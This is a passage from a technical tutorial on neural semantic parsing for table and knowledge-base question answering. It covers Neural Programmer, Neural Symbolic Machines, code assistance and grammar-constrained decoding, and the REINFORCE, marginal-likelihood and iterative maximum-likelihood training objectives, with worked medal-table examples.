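This result matches the probabilities, since argmax selects CHN if the filter removes the USA and selects the USA otherwise. Raising the probability of "less than" by 0.01 moves 0.01 from the USA to CHN, so the gradient passes back through argmax to the filtering step. A tie doesn't rule out either row, so argmin on Silver would return both GBR and RUS. The first and last operations use the same subtraction, but with a row's position in the table instead of its value in the column.

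Because of the cut-off at zero, GBR's result would stay at 0 if its selector value moved a little either way. If GBR were the right answer, this operation would therefore send back no gradient towards it until the total for the rows above it, now 1.2, fell below GBR's selector value of 1.0.

### Connecting words with cells

The 2015 network learned to match text through two passes of attention. The 2016 version's select operation looks once per question for cells that match a phrase in the question. This matching isn't learned, so it works on names that never appeared in training, but it can't connect "Italian" with Italy. Pasupat and Liang's parser also tied names to words in the question, and failures to make that link accounted for 25% of its errors on development data.

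During training, a network could memorise a phrase that matches a table cell along with the answer, such as the name in "What was claudia roll's time?", which is about one swimmer in one table. Neelakantan and colleagues therefore anonymised the phrases that match a cell. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) trained a copy of the network and traced its choices back to the words that influenced them most. Preprocessing for that copy added generic markers to questions that matched the table, and the network treated the markers as ordinary words. The marker for a table match was the only trigger Mudrakarta and colleagues listed for the print operation.

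The column selector also receives a yes-or-no feature for each column, which is 1 if any cell in that column matches a phrase in the question. For example, "How many silver medals did CHN win?" doesn't contain the word "nation", but CHN appears in the Nation column, so that column's feature is 1, which helps the selector pick it.

In one published example, the network had to find "the total number of runner-ups listed on the chart". It correctly applied select to the Outcome column and then counted. "Outcome" occurs only 8 times in the training data, and Neelakantan and colleagues replaced every word with fewer than 10 occurrences by a single unknown-word token. They cite the example as evidence that the network adapts to unfamiliar column names. The network did adapt, but it probably relied mostly on the match feature to choose the column, since it received the column's name only as the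 unknown-word token.

### When the answer could come from several places

The answer to Q1 could come from counting rows or from one of the two cells that happen to hold a 2. Pasupat and Liang found that the answer appears in a table cell for 69.1% of their development questions, and some of those matches must be coincidental. Text answers can also be ambiguous, because the same name can occur in several rows.

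The remedy in both cases is to compute the loss mainly or entirely on whichever reading the network already comes closest to. For a computed number the loss is

L_scalar = ½ (scalar answer − true answer)² ÷ number of rows.

Training skips any example whose loss exceeds a threshold, since such examples made it unstable. For an answer made of table entries, with M rows and C columns, the loss is

L_lookup = Σ min[−log(lookup)] − (1/MC) Σ log(1 − lookup).

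The first sum runs over the items in the answer. For each item, the minimum selects the matching cell with the highest probability. The second sum penalises probability on cells outside the answer.

Suppose the question is "How many silver medals did RUS win?" The answer, 4, is in both RUS's and GBR's Silver cells. If the network gives RUS's cell a probability of 0.6 and GBR's 0.3, the first term is −log 0.6 = 0.51, and its gradient raises only the probability of RUS's cell. If the probabilities were swapped, it would raise only GBR's. The objective in Liang's survey, which adds up the probabilities of everything that gives the right answer, would raise both. Using only the best match makes training favor one cell earlier, and correcting a wrong choice then depends on other tables, where the two rows hold different numbers.

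If the answer is a number that also appears in the table, the final loss is a soft minimum of L_scalar and L_lookup. A common form is

softmin(a, b) = −log(e^−a + e^−b),

whose gradient is an average of the two separate gradients, weighted towards the smaller loss. With losses of 0.5 for counting and 2 for looking up, counting gets 82% of the weight and looking up 18%. So a network that already leans towards counting on Q1 gets pushed mostly further that way, but the other reading stays alive. As in 2015, a constant scales up L_lookup, and here it is 50.

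Some answers are neither numbers nor entries in the table. Training leaves those questions out, and the evaluation counts them as wrong. Later systems faced the same ambiguity. *TAPAS* (2020), a network that predicts either a set of cells or a number, also had to find its answer cells in WikiTableQuestions by matching the answer against the table.

### The scores

| System | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
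| Pasupat and Liang's parser | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| Neural Programmer, one network | 34.1% | 34.2% |
| Neural Programmer, 15 networks | 37.5% | 37.7% |

The 15 networks differ only in their random starting weights. At each step, the ensemble averages their probabilities for operations and columns and picks the most probable operation and column. It answers about 26 more of the 4,344 test questions correctly than the parser does, which is too few to conclude that the ensemble is better. A single network scored about three percentage points below the parser.

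Even so, the result was surprising for a network trained on so few examples. Networks that produced the answer directly, without a program, had single-digit accuracy, and a version of Neural Programmer that made hard choices during training failed to learn. The system needed no grammar, as Neelakantan and colleagues stress, but it still relied on handwritten matching rules, the parser's preprocessing of numbers and dates, and a list of operations modelled on the parser's.

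At least one of the 15 networks had the right answer for 50.5% of the development questions (the oracle score), but averaging the networks gave the right answer for only 37.5%. A better way of choosing among programs could gain some of that 13-point difference, though probably not all of it, because when the answer is a small number, one of 15 attempts may match it by luck.

Haug, Ganea and Grnarova (2017), in *Neural Multi-Step Reasoning for Question Answering on Semi-Structured Tables*, by contrast kept Pasupat and Liang's grammar to propose programs and trained a neural network only to rank them. They got 34.8% with one network and 38.7% with 15, each about a point better than Neural Programmer. Such similar scores from two such different designs suggest that the data limited both. Haug and colleagues blame weak supervision, the small training set and the many unanswerable questions. Systems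 built on large language models have since scored far higher. Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs*, report 75.8% on the same test set, and Wang and colleagues reach 79.7%.

### Overfitting and ablations

A single network scored 53% on its own training questions, nearly 20 points more than on new ones. Neelakantan and colleagues interpreted the gap as serious overfitting and expected more data to help a lot. They had already taken strong measures against overfitting, such as randomly replacing a tenth of the question's words with the unknown-word token and penalising large weights (weight decay). But 53% is also low for questions the network had trained on. This kind of program can't answer roughly a fifth of the dataset, so the network was failing on about a third of the training questions that it could perhaps have answered.

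To see which changes mattered, they removed them one at a time and retrained.

| Version | Development accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 34.1% |
| Without anonymised matches | 33.7% |
| Without the column-match feature | 31.1% |
| Without dropout and weight decay | 30.3% |

The column-match feature adds 3 points of accuracy, or about 85 questions, and dropout and weight decay together add nearly 4. Anonymising adds only 0.4 points, or about 11 questions. When Mudrakarta and colleagues retrained the full network, they got 33.5%. Retraining alone lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points, so anonymising may not have helped at all.

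Word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text didn't help either. Neelakantan and colleagues suggest that such vectors put "maximum" and "minimum" close together because the two words occur in similar sentences, but the network has to map them to opposite operations.

### What the learned programs look like

All of these programs returned the right answer.

| Question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
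|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many games had more than 1,500 in attendance? | reset | reset | ≥ on Attendance | count |
| Who had more silver medals, Cuba or Brazil? | argmax on Nation | select on Nation | argmax on Silver | print Nation |
| Which nation earned the most gold medals? | reset | previous | first | print Nation |

The attendance program is nearly right, but it uses "at least" instead of the question's "more than", so it would miscount if any game had drawn exactly 1,500 people. Haug and colleagues noticed the same mistake in their system, which treated "before December 1965" as including that date, and they suspect weak supervision is the cause. The two operations give different answers only when a cell equals the number in the question, so most training examples don't help the model tell them apart.

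The first step of the Cuba and Brazil program, argmax, has no effect because select overwrites the row selector in the next step. The remaining three steps are a sound way to answer the question.

The gold medal program, from Mudrakarta and colleagues, gets the right answer only by luck. It never looks at the Gold column. With every row selected, *previous* shifts the selection up by one row, which drops the last row, and *first* then picks the top row. The answer is right because the table lists nations in order of golds. The program probably uses *previous* because some medal tables end in a row of totals, which it has to leave out. Mudrakarta and colleagues also found that the network is less accurate when the rows are reordered or the question gains a few words that add no meaning.

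Neelakantan and colleagues sorted the programs behind the correct development answers by type. Of these, 30.7% computed a number and 69.3% looked up cells.

| Type of program | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| count alone | 6.5% |
| comparison, then count | 2.1% |
| select, then count | 22.1% |
| most frequent entry, then print | 1.7% |
| first or last, then print | 9.5% |
| argmax or argmin, then print | 13.5% |
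| select, then print | 17.5% |
| select, then a superlative or row-order operation, then print | 27.1% |

Two thirds of the correct programs use select, the plain text match. Only 2.1% use comparisons with a number, which were common in the synthetic questions of 2015. The program types listed cover all the correct programs, and none combines a comparison with a superlative, as Q2 requires. The network had the operations for Q2 but apparently got few or no questions of that kind right.

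### Where the design runs out

The network always takes four steps, so it cannot answer questions that need more. That limit probably mattered little, since most of the question types in the table above need only two or three.

Memory was a tighter constraint. Neelakantan and colleagues trained only on tables with fewer than 100 rows because longer ones didn't fit in their graphics processor's memory, although they tested on tables of every length. Soft selection requires computing every operation on every column at each step. The argmax formula also compares each row with every other row, which takes 10,000 comparisons per column for 100 rows and a million for 1,000.

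The harder limit is that each step can pass on only a selection of rows. In the 2015 version, Neelakantan and colleagues let difference, `and` and `or` use earlier results. In the 2016 version, no operation can use a result older than the latest row selector, or any computed number. "Which nations won more silvers than GBR?" takes only a lookup and a comparison, but the network can only compare against a number written in the question. It can find GBR's row and print its silver count, 4, but it can't pass that number to the next step.

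## How does a Neural Symbolic Machine write and run a program?

The Neural Symbolic Machine stores every intermediate result under a name that any later step of the program can refer to. A program can look up GBR's silver count, store the result, 4, and compare every nation with it, which Neural Programmer can't do. The network also picks a single option at every step, both during and after training.

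*Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant et al., 2016) divides the system into a "programmer", a "computer" and a "manager". The programmer is a neural network that turns the question into a program, and it is the only part that learns. The computer is an interpreter that runs the program. The manager is ordinary code that compares the program's answer with the known one and returns a reward used to train the programmer.

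Many questions in the first experiments have several correct answers, so the reward is an F1 score. This combines precision (the share of returned answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the program returned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a question has four correct answers and the program returns two of them and nothing else, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the reward is 0.67.

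The programmer is an encoder-decoder that also uses attention, so the decoder can look back at individual words of the question. Its states have 50 numbers, compared with 256 in Neural Programmer. Before the encoder reads a question, separate software called an entity linker finds the names in it and matches them to entries in the database. Preprocessing then hides the names, as in the 2016 version of Neural Programmer, so "who plays meg in family guy" becomes "who plays ENT in ENT ENT". The linker finds the main entity in about 94% of questions. Programs have to start from something the linker found, so the network mostly can't answer the other questions, however well it learns.

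A Neural Symbolic Machine writes its programs in a simplified form of Lisp, a programming language that puts each instruction in parentheses with the function's name first. Liang and colleagues left out loops and conditional branches, which questions of this kind rarely need. The interpreter runs each expression as soon as the decoder writes its closing parenthesis. A special token ends the program, and the last result is the answer.

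### Programs on Freebase

Liang and colleagues first built the Neural Symbolic Machine for Freebase, which stores facts as triples such as (Abraham Lincoln, place of birth, Hodgenville). The triples form a graph, with entities as nodes and properties as labelled edges. After the team removed housekeeping properties and those with text values, the graph had 23,000 properties, 82 million nodes and 417 million edges. The system's programs can use only four functions.

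| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| (Hop r p) | everything that property p connects to the entities in r |
| (ArgMax r p) | the members of r with the highest value of p |
| (ArgMin r p) | the members of r with the lowest value of p |
| (Filter r₁ r₂ p) | the members of r₁ that p connects to some member of r₂ |

Here r, r₁ and r₂ are names of stored lists. ArgMax and ArgMin work on numbers and dates.

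The question about Meg shows why Filter takes two lists. Freebase doesn't link a character directly to an actor. It has a node for each appearance, with edges to the character, the series and the actor. The entity linker stores Meg Griffin as R1 and Family Guy as R2, and a suitable program is then

| Expression | Result | Name |
|---|---|---|
| (Hop R1 appeared-in) | Meg's appearances | R3 |
| (Filter R3 R2 series) | her appearances in Family Guy | R4 |
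| (Hop R4 actor) | the actors in those appearances | R5 |

Of the programs the trained network wrote, 62.9% had one expression, 29.8% had two and 6.9% had three.

The questions came from WebQuestionsSP, the dataset for which Yih and colleagues wrote queries. They started from 5,810 questions taken from Google's search suggestions and set aside 1,073 for which they couldn't write a complete query, such as "where did romans go?". That left 3,098 questions for training and 1,639 for testing. The Neural Symbolic Machine used the answers but did not use the queries.

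Many of the answers in WebQuestionsSP are wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked 100 of the test questions by hand and judged only 52 of the answers correct. For example, the answer given for where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". Other answers are out of date, which matters less here. The dataset names Ollanta Humala as president of Peru, which was true in August 2015, the date of the last Freebase release, so a program that runs on that release should return Humala. The age of the data is a bigger problem for newer systems, and Zhang and colleagues count around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that still test on WebQuestionsSP or a harder dataset derived from it.

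### Moving to tables

*Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) applies the design to WikiTableQuestions. It turns each table into a graph of rows and cells, as Pasupat and Liang did. In the medal table, an edge labelled Silver runs from CHN's row to the cell holding 11. Reading a column is then the same operation as following a property in Freebase. But the questions need more than four functions, so the 2018 version has about twenty.

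| Functions | What they do |
|---|---|
| hop | read a column for the given rows |
| argmax, argmin | keep the rows with the highest or lowest value in a column |
| filter with >, ≥, < or ≤ | keep the rows whose value is above or below a given number or date |
| filter-in, filter-not-in | keep the rows whose text contains, or doesn't contain, a given phrase |
| first, last | keep the top or bottom row of those given |
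| previous, next | move to the row above or below |
| count | count the given rows |
| max, min, average, sum | compute a number from a column |
| mode | find a column's most common value |
| same-as | find the rows that match a given row in some column |
| diff | subtract one row's value from another's |

This covers most of what Neural Programmer's 15 operations do and brings back the arithmetic that the 2016 version of Neural Programmer had dropped.

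A Neural Symbolic Machine can filter any stored set of rows, so a program can apply one condition after another. For "How many nations won more than 5 silvers and fewer than 10 golds?", a program can filter all the rows on Silver, filter the result on Gold, and count. On the four-row medal table it would return 1, since only CHN meets both conditions. Neural Programmer could not answer this question.

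Named results also let a program work on two sets of rows at once. One test question asks how many more passengers flew to Los Angeles than to Saskatoon. The trained network wrote

1. (filter-in all_rows [saskatoon] City), stored as v0
2. (filter-in all_rows [los angeles] City), stored as v1
3. (diff v1 v0 Passengers)

Neural Programmer has only one row selector, so finding the second city would erase the first.

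The function definitions also allow a program that answers "Which nations won more silvers than GBR?". It would find GBR's row with filter-in and apply max to that row's Silver value, which returns 4 as a number. It could then filter the whole table for rows with more than 4 silvers and read their Nation column, returning USA and CHN.

### Running Q2 step by step

Q2 is "Which nation with fewer than 10 golds won the most silvers?" At the start, the interpreter has the full table stored as all_rows, and preprocessing has stored the 10 from the question. A correct program has three expressions.

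| Expression | What the interpreter finds | Name |
|---|---|---|
| (filter< all_rows [10] Gold) | the rows for GBR, CHN and RUS | v1 |
| (argmax v1 Silver) | CHN's row, with 11 silvers | v2 |
| (hop v2 Nation) | CHN | v3 |

The decoder then writes the end token, and the value of v3 is the answer. The USA never reaches the argmax step, so its 12 silvers can't affect the result. During Neural Programmer's training, by contrast, the USA would stay partly selected until the network gave the filter a probability of 1.

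For this to work, the decoder has to choose the name v1 at the right moment. The key-variable memory makes this possible. Each entry has two parts:

- The value is the stored result, such as the three rows in v1, and it stays in the interpreter.
- The key is a list of numbers that represents the result inside the network. For a result computed by the program, it is the decoder's state at the moment when it wrote the closing parenthesis. For a name in the question, it is the average of the encoder's states over the words of that name.

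Once the interpreter has stored v1, the token "v1" joins the list of tokens the decoder can write, with the key as its vector. The decoder then scores this token against its current state like any other.

Suppose the decoder has written "(argmax" and must choose between all_rows and v1. Real keys have at least 50 numbers, but this example uses two. The decoder's state is (1, 0.5), the key for all_rows is (0.2, 0.4) and the key for v1 is (1.5, 0.6). Multiplying the state by each key, number by number, and adding the products gives scores of 0.4 for all_rows and 1.8 for v1. A softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80. Choosing all_rows would lead to the answer "USA" and earn no reward.

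Training can improve this choice in two places. When a program that uses v1 earns a reward, the gradient changes the decoder's current state and also flows back through the key to the earlier step at which the decoder finished the filter expression. The network therefore learns to produce keys that will be easy to find later. The gradient can't pass through the value, because a list of rows can't change by a tiny amount.

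The network never receives the stored values either. It has no direct way to tell how many rows v1 holds, which is partly why the same program works on tables of any size. The drawback is that the network can't adjust the rest of the program based on a result. If only one nation had fewer than 10 golds, the argmax would be unnecessary, but the decoder would probably write it anyway. Neural Programmer has the same limitation, since its history network records which operations and columns the model chose but not what they returned.

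The key-variable memory empties after each program. It is separate from the memory buffer, which keeps successful programs for use later in training.

### Ruling out tokens that would fail

The interpreter has access to the stored values and uses them to limit what the decoder can write. Liang and colleagues call this code assistance, after the feature in programming editors that suggests valid ways to finish a line. Before the decoder writes each token, the interpreter lists the valid choices, and the softmax assigns probabilities only to those.

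Some of these checks concern syntax. After an opening parenthesis the next token must be a function, and after Hop it must be the name of a stored list. Other checks depend on the data. After "(Hop R1", where R1 holds Meg Griffin, the interpreter looks up which properties Meg Griffin has in Freebase and allows only those. This check reduces the decoder's choices from all 23,000 properties to fewer than 100 on average.

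The reduction multiplies with each step. Two Hops in a row allow 23,000 × 23,000, or about 529 million, pairs of properties without the check, and at most about 10,000 with it. This is a large part of why the system could learn from answers at all, because the search has to find a program before that program can be rewarded.

The checks add computation because the interpreter has to query the graph constantly while the decoder writes. Liang and colleagues used 100 decoders running in parallel and 50 servers holding Freebase to train one small network.

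On tables, the checks depend on each column's type. After "(argmax v1" in the program for Q2, the decoder can choose Rank, Gold or Silver, but not Nation, which holds text. The same check would have prevented Neural Programmer from applying argmax to the Nation column in the Cuba and Brazil program from the previous section. At least four of the 17 tokens in the full Q2 program are forced, namely the three closing parentheses and the 10, which is the only number in the question.

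Code assistance can only rule out programs that fail to run. After "(argmax v1", Gold and Silver are both valid, and the network can learn which one the question refers to only through training.

### The same idea in today's language models

Language models that write database queries often use a similar check, called grammar-constrained decoding. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026), in *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, define it as follows. Let G be a grammar for the query language and let y be the tokens written so far. The set of allowed next tokens is

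A(y) = every token t such that some valid query in G begins with y followed by t.

The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. A schema-aware grammar also limits table and column names to those in the database. OpenAI now offers the method commercially, and its *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* shows developers how to supply a grammar so that the model writes only strings the grammar accepts.

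Whether the constraint helps depends on the model and the grammar. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick tested four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on 1,034 questions from Spider, a standard set of questions paired with SQL queries. These are the accuracies when the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Model size (parameters) | Without grammar | With grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.5% | 13.9% |
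| 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 35.1% |
| 3 billion | 47.7% | 44.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.3% | 60.0% |

The constraint lowered accuracy for the two larger models because the grammar was incomplete. For example, it couldn't express outer joins or the condition IS NOT NULL. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the allowed tokens, so the constraint changes the output only when the grammar rejects the model's preferred query. The larger models often preferred correct queries that the grammar rejected. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that, with a corrected SQL grammar, the constraint helped every model tested on the same Spider questions. The two results are consistent if the constraint's effect depends on the quality of the grammar.

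The Neural Symbolic Machine avoids this problem because the same software defines the language and checks the tokens, so it shouldn't reject a program that it could run. The checks could also help it most, because its network was tiny and started from random weights, while a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of correct SQL.

A grammar alone does less than code assistance because it doesn't run anything. *ChopChop* (2025) similarly distinguishes syntactic constraints, on the form of the text, from semantic constraints, on what the program does. One example is a rule that forbids even integers. After "1+2", the rule blocks "+" because the 2 would then be complete, but it allows another "2" because the number could still become 221.

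The closest modern relative of code assistance is probably the system in *GraphRAFT* (Clemedtson and Shi, 2025), which queries databases stored as graphs. It finds the entities in a question, lists the valid queries around them in the graph, and masks any token that doesn't continue one of those queries. In one example, the language model was about to close the quotation marks after "X-linked ichthyosis", but the node in the graph is named "X-linked ichthyosis syndrome", so the mask forced the model to continue. Clemedtson and Shi call the resulting queries provably correct, but they guarantee only that a query runs and matches the graph, so a valid query can still answer a different question from the one asked.

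Strict output constraints can also limit which problems a model can solve. *CRANE* (2025) proves that a language model allowed to output only a 0 or a 1 almost certainly can't solve some problems, such as whether two points in a network are connected, that it could solve if it were allowed to write out intermediate steps. This is less of a problem for the Neural Symbolic Machine because the interpreter does the multi-step computation. But its decoder can't write out any reasoning about what the question means before it starts on the program.

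### Can soft selection handle a database the size of Freebase?

The two teams disagreed about whose design was more limited. Liang and colleagues argue that Neural Programmer's approach is "not applicable to a large KB such as Freebase". In the workshop version of their paper, they say that earlier systems of this kind, which needed differentiable memory, could not scale beyond "small synthetic tasks".

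Neelakantan and colleagues applied Neural Programmer to real Wikipedia tables the same year, so the word "synthetic" soon went out of date, but the point about size was sound. Neural Programmer's comparison operations compute a value for every row in every column. If Freebase were a single table with 82 million rows and 23,000 columns, each operation would produce about 1.9 trillion values, or 7.5 terabytes at four bytes each. Neelakantan and colleagues were already running out of memory with tables of 100 rows. With hard selection, the Neural Symbolic Machine's interpreter follows one property from one stored list without processing the rest of the graph.

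Four years later, a team at Google showed that soft selection could scale much further than this. Cohen, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Neural Methods for Reasoning With a Symbolic Knowledge Base*, store only the facts that exist. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, and three sparse matrices (which store only their non-zero entries) record which is which. Following a blend of relations from a blend of entities takes two steps:

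1. Give each fact a weight equal to the weight of its subject times the weight of its relation.
2. For each object, add up the weights of the facts that point to it.

Suppose the question is "Where was Lincoln born?" and the network gives place of birth a weight of 0.8 and place of death 0.2. Hodgenville gets 0.8 and Washington 0.2. Both numbers change smoothly with the weights on the relations, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network. The amount of computation grows with the number of facts rather than with the number of entities times the number of relations.

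Cohen and colleagues trained this system on WebQuestionsSP with 43.7 million Freebase facts, 12.9 million entities and 616 relations. The facts fit in the memory of three 12-gigabyte graphics processors, and one pass through the training questions took less than 10 minutes. The system's top answer was right for 52.7% of questions, compared with 67.8% and 68.1% for two systems that first retrieve a small part of the graph for each question. Cohen and colleagues kept their network deliberately simple, so the gap may be weak evidence about soft selection itself.

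So Liang and colleagues were right about Neural Programmer as it stood, but wrong to suggest that soft selection can't work on a large database. But Cohen and colleagues used only about a tenth of the edges in the 2016 graph and fewer than 3% of its relations. They kept only the facts within two steps of an entity mentioned in some question, which a system couldn't do if it had to answer anything a user might ask. Their experiments also only followed relations, without operations such as argmax.

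Neelakantan and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that the Neural Symbolic Machine's programs were much simpler than theirs because it used "only 2 discrete operations" and at most three steps. The search for training programs on Freebase did use only Hop and Filter, and allowed at most three expressions. Neural Programmer had 15 operations and four steps.

But the difficulty also depends on how many choices each step has. A single Hop chooses among 23,000 properties, while a Neural Programmer step on a table with six columns has at most 15 × 6 = 90 combinations. Four such steps give about 66 million programs, fewer than the 529 million pairs of properties that two unchecked Hops allow. The programs are also short more because of the dataset than the design, since Cohen and colleagues note that every question in WebQuestionsSP needs a chain of only one or two relations.

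The 2018 version mostly settles this complaint. With about twenty functions, it answered the WikiTableQuestions questions more accurately than Neural Programmer did, which showed that named results and exact operations work for complicated questions and not only for large databases. The larger set of functions did make the search harder, because an untrained network has many more ways to write a program that runs but returns the wrong answer to a new question.

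## Why does learning from answers alone require a search for programs?

Gradient descent can't train the Neural Symbolic Machine through its interpreter, which runs one definite program and returns one definite answer.

Suppose a network answering Q1 ("How many nations won more than 5 silver medals?") gives the greater operation a probability of 0.8 and reset 0.2. Hard selection picks greater, and count returns 2. If training moves the probability of greater to 0.81 or 0.6, the program and the answer stay the same. Once the probability falls below 0.5, hard selection picks reset and the answer jumps to 4. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump, so it doesn't show which way to change the probability. Neelakantan and colleagues were referring to this in 2015 when they called the space of programs "non-smooth", and they noted that earlier parsers usually added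 a search to gradient descent.

In such a search, the network generates complete programs, the interpreter runs them, and training raises the probability of those that return the known answer. The interpreter therefore doesn't need to be differentiable. The main difficulty is finding any programs that return that answer.

### Thirteen million programs for four columns

The 2016 version of Neural Programmer chooses one of 15 operations and a column at each step. The medal table has 4 columns, so there are at most 60 choices per step and 60⁴, or about 13 million, four-step programs. Six of the operations (count, reset, first, last, previous and next) ignore the column, which leaves 42 different choices per step and about 3.1 million programs. About 370,000 of these end in count or print, which they must do to return an answer. With ten columns, there would be about 85 million programs instead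 of 3.1 million.

Other tasks have far larger spaces of programs. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a parser on instructions about people in coloured hats and shirts who change places, and counted more than 10¹⁵ well-formed programs.

Soft selection doesn't go through these programs one by one. At each step it computes at most 60 results, blends them and passes the blend on, so four steps take at most 240 results. In the earlier worked example for Q1, the blended count was 2.48. That is exactly the average answer the network would give if it drew its programs at random, since 72% of them return 2, 8% return 3 and 20% return 4. One pass through the network therefore reflects every program that the network considers possible. (With argmax, the blend no longer always equals the average.)

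But a good average answer doesn't guarantee a high chance of the right answer. In Q1 that chance is 0.72. In the earlier example with gold medals, the loss was zero although no available program returned the right answer. Scoring complete programs avoids this mistake but requires finding the good ones.

### Deriving the REINFORCE gradient

Write p(z) for the probability that the network gives to program z, given the question and the table, and R(z) for the program's reward. To keep things simple, let the reward be 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

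J = Σ p(z) R(z), with the sum over all programs.

The interpreter returns the same result whenever it runs the same program on the same table, so R(z) is a fixed number. Only p(z) depends on the network's weights. Writing ∇ for the rate of change with respect to those weights,

∇J = Σ R(z) ∇p(z).

This sum has millions of terms. But the rate of change of a logarithm is ∇log p(z) = ∇p(z) ÷ p(z), so ∇p(z) = p(z) ∇log p(z), and

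∇J = Σ p(z) R(z) ∇log p(z).

The right-hand side is an average over programs, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be estimated from a sample. Training draws a few programs from the network, runs them, and averages R(z) ∇log p(z) over them. The interpreter affects this estimate only through the number R(z). The log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient.

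*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this method, called REINFORCE, and proved that its average update points in a direction that increases the expected reward. The proof does not establish how many samples are needed to estimate that average.

Williams's rule also subtracts a baseline B from the reward:

∇J = Σ p(z) [R(z) − B] ∇log p(z)

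The baseline leaves the estimate's average unchanged, because Σ p(z) B ∇log p(z) = B Σ ∇p(z), which is zero since the probabilities always add up to 1. It makes the estimate vary less from one sample to the next. It also lowers the probability of a program with a below-average reward, whereas previously a reward of 0 had no effect. Williams's theory did not determine which baseline works best. Liang and colleagues use the average reward for the question, B = Σ p(z) R(z).

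A single reward covers the whole program, so it doesn't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones. Suppose the network answers Q2 ("Which nation with fewer than 10 golds won the most silvers?") with a correct filter but then takes the argmax of Gold instead of Silver. The program returns GBR and gets zero reward. If the baseline is above zero, the update lowers the probability of every token in the program, including those of the correct filter.

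### Three objectives in one notation

*Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (Misra, Chang and colleagues, 2018) divides training into a search step, which finds candidate programs, and an update step, which changes the model's weights. REINFORCE is one possible update, and there are two alternatives.

Maximum marginal likelihood is the objective from Liang's survey. In this notation it raises the logarithm of the same sum, log Σ p(z) R(z).

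Iterative maximum likelihood picks the best program found so far, z\*, and raises log p(z\*) as though z\* were annotated as correct. Liang and colleagues call z\* a pseudo-gold program. In the version Agarwal and colleagues describe, training raises the average of log p(z) over every successful program found so far.

All three gradients have the form Σ w(z) ∇log p(z), and they differ only in the weight w(z).

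| Objective | What training raises | Weight w(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (REINFORCE) | Σ p(z) R(z) | p(z) R(z) |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | log Σ p(z) R(z) | p(z) R(z) ÷ Σ p(z) R(z) |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | log p(z\*) | 1 for z\*, 0 for every other program |

Misra and colleagues' more general equation also covers methods that lower a wrong program's score only when it comes too close to a right program's score.

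This example has only four possible programs. B and C return the right answer, and B is the pseudo-gold program. The last three columns show how strongly each objective pushes each program's score up or down.

| Program | Probability | Reward | Expected reward | Marginal likelihood | Iterative ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
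| C | 0.1 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The gradient of marginal likelihood points in the same direction as that of expected reward. Here it is twice as large, because it is divided by the total probability of the successful programs, 0.5. Iterative maximum likelihood lowers the probability of C, even though C also returns the right answer. This example doesn't show which method is better when B or C is right only by luck.

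Guu and colleagues explain that REINFORCE and marginal likelihood both depend on the total probability of the successful programs for each question. Over a dataset, REINFORCE maximises the sum of these totals, while marginal likelihood maximises their product. With two questions, totals of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as totals of 0.5 and 0.5, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. Marginal likelihood therefore gives more weight to questions that the network currently gets wrong.

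### The cold start

In an untrained network, B and C might have a thousandth of their former probabilities, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The push on B's score would then fall to about 0.0004 under expected reward, but it would be about 0.8 under marginal likelihood and about 1 under iterative maximum likelihood. The two likelihood objectives therefore still give a strong gradient, but only if the search has found B. A sample of five programs would contain neither B nor C 99.75% of the time, leaving no program with the right answer to train on under any of the three objectives.

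Training has a cold start problem because an untrained network almost never writes a rewarded program, and so gets almost no signal to learn from. Mou, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Coupling Distributed and Symbolic Execution for Natural Language Queries*, estimated the odds for synthetic tables of 10 rows and 10 columns. Each of a program's four steps chose one of six operations and one of the 10 columns, which gives 60⁴ possible programs, so a random guess has about a 1 in 13 million chance of being the correct one. A random guess still has about a 1 in 100 chance of returning the right answer, because the table has 100 cells. Almost all the early rewards therefore go to wrong programs that happen to return the right answer. In their experiments, REINFORCE was slow to start learning and then got stuck on poor solutions, so they first trained the column choices to match those of a purely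 neural network.

Neural Programmer failed to learn on WikiTableQuestions when it was trained with REINFORCE and made hard choices during training. Neelakantan and colleagues suspect that, with millions of programs to search for each question, the network earned a reward too rarely to update its weights. Mou and colleagues' estimate suggests a slightly different explanation. On a real table, a random program might return the right answer once in a few hundred tries, which is rare but not hopeless. The larger problem may have been that most of these rewards went to wrong programs, which vary from table to table and so don't teach the network anything consistent.

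The Neural Symbolic Machine did no better on the same data when trained with REINFORCE alone. Liang and colleagues trained its table version this way in 2018, and it got less than 10% of WikiTableQuestions' development questions right. The same network reached 39.7% with marginal likelihood and 36.8% with iterative maximum likelihood. But both of those methods trained on programs that a separate search had already collected, so the gap of about 30 points reflects the value of that search more than the choice of objective.

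### Why a bigger beam doesn't help enough

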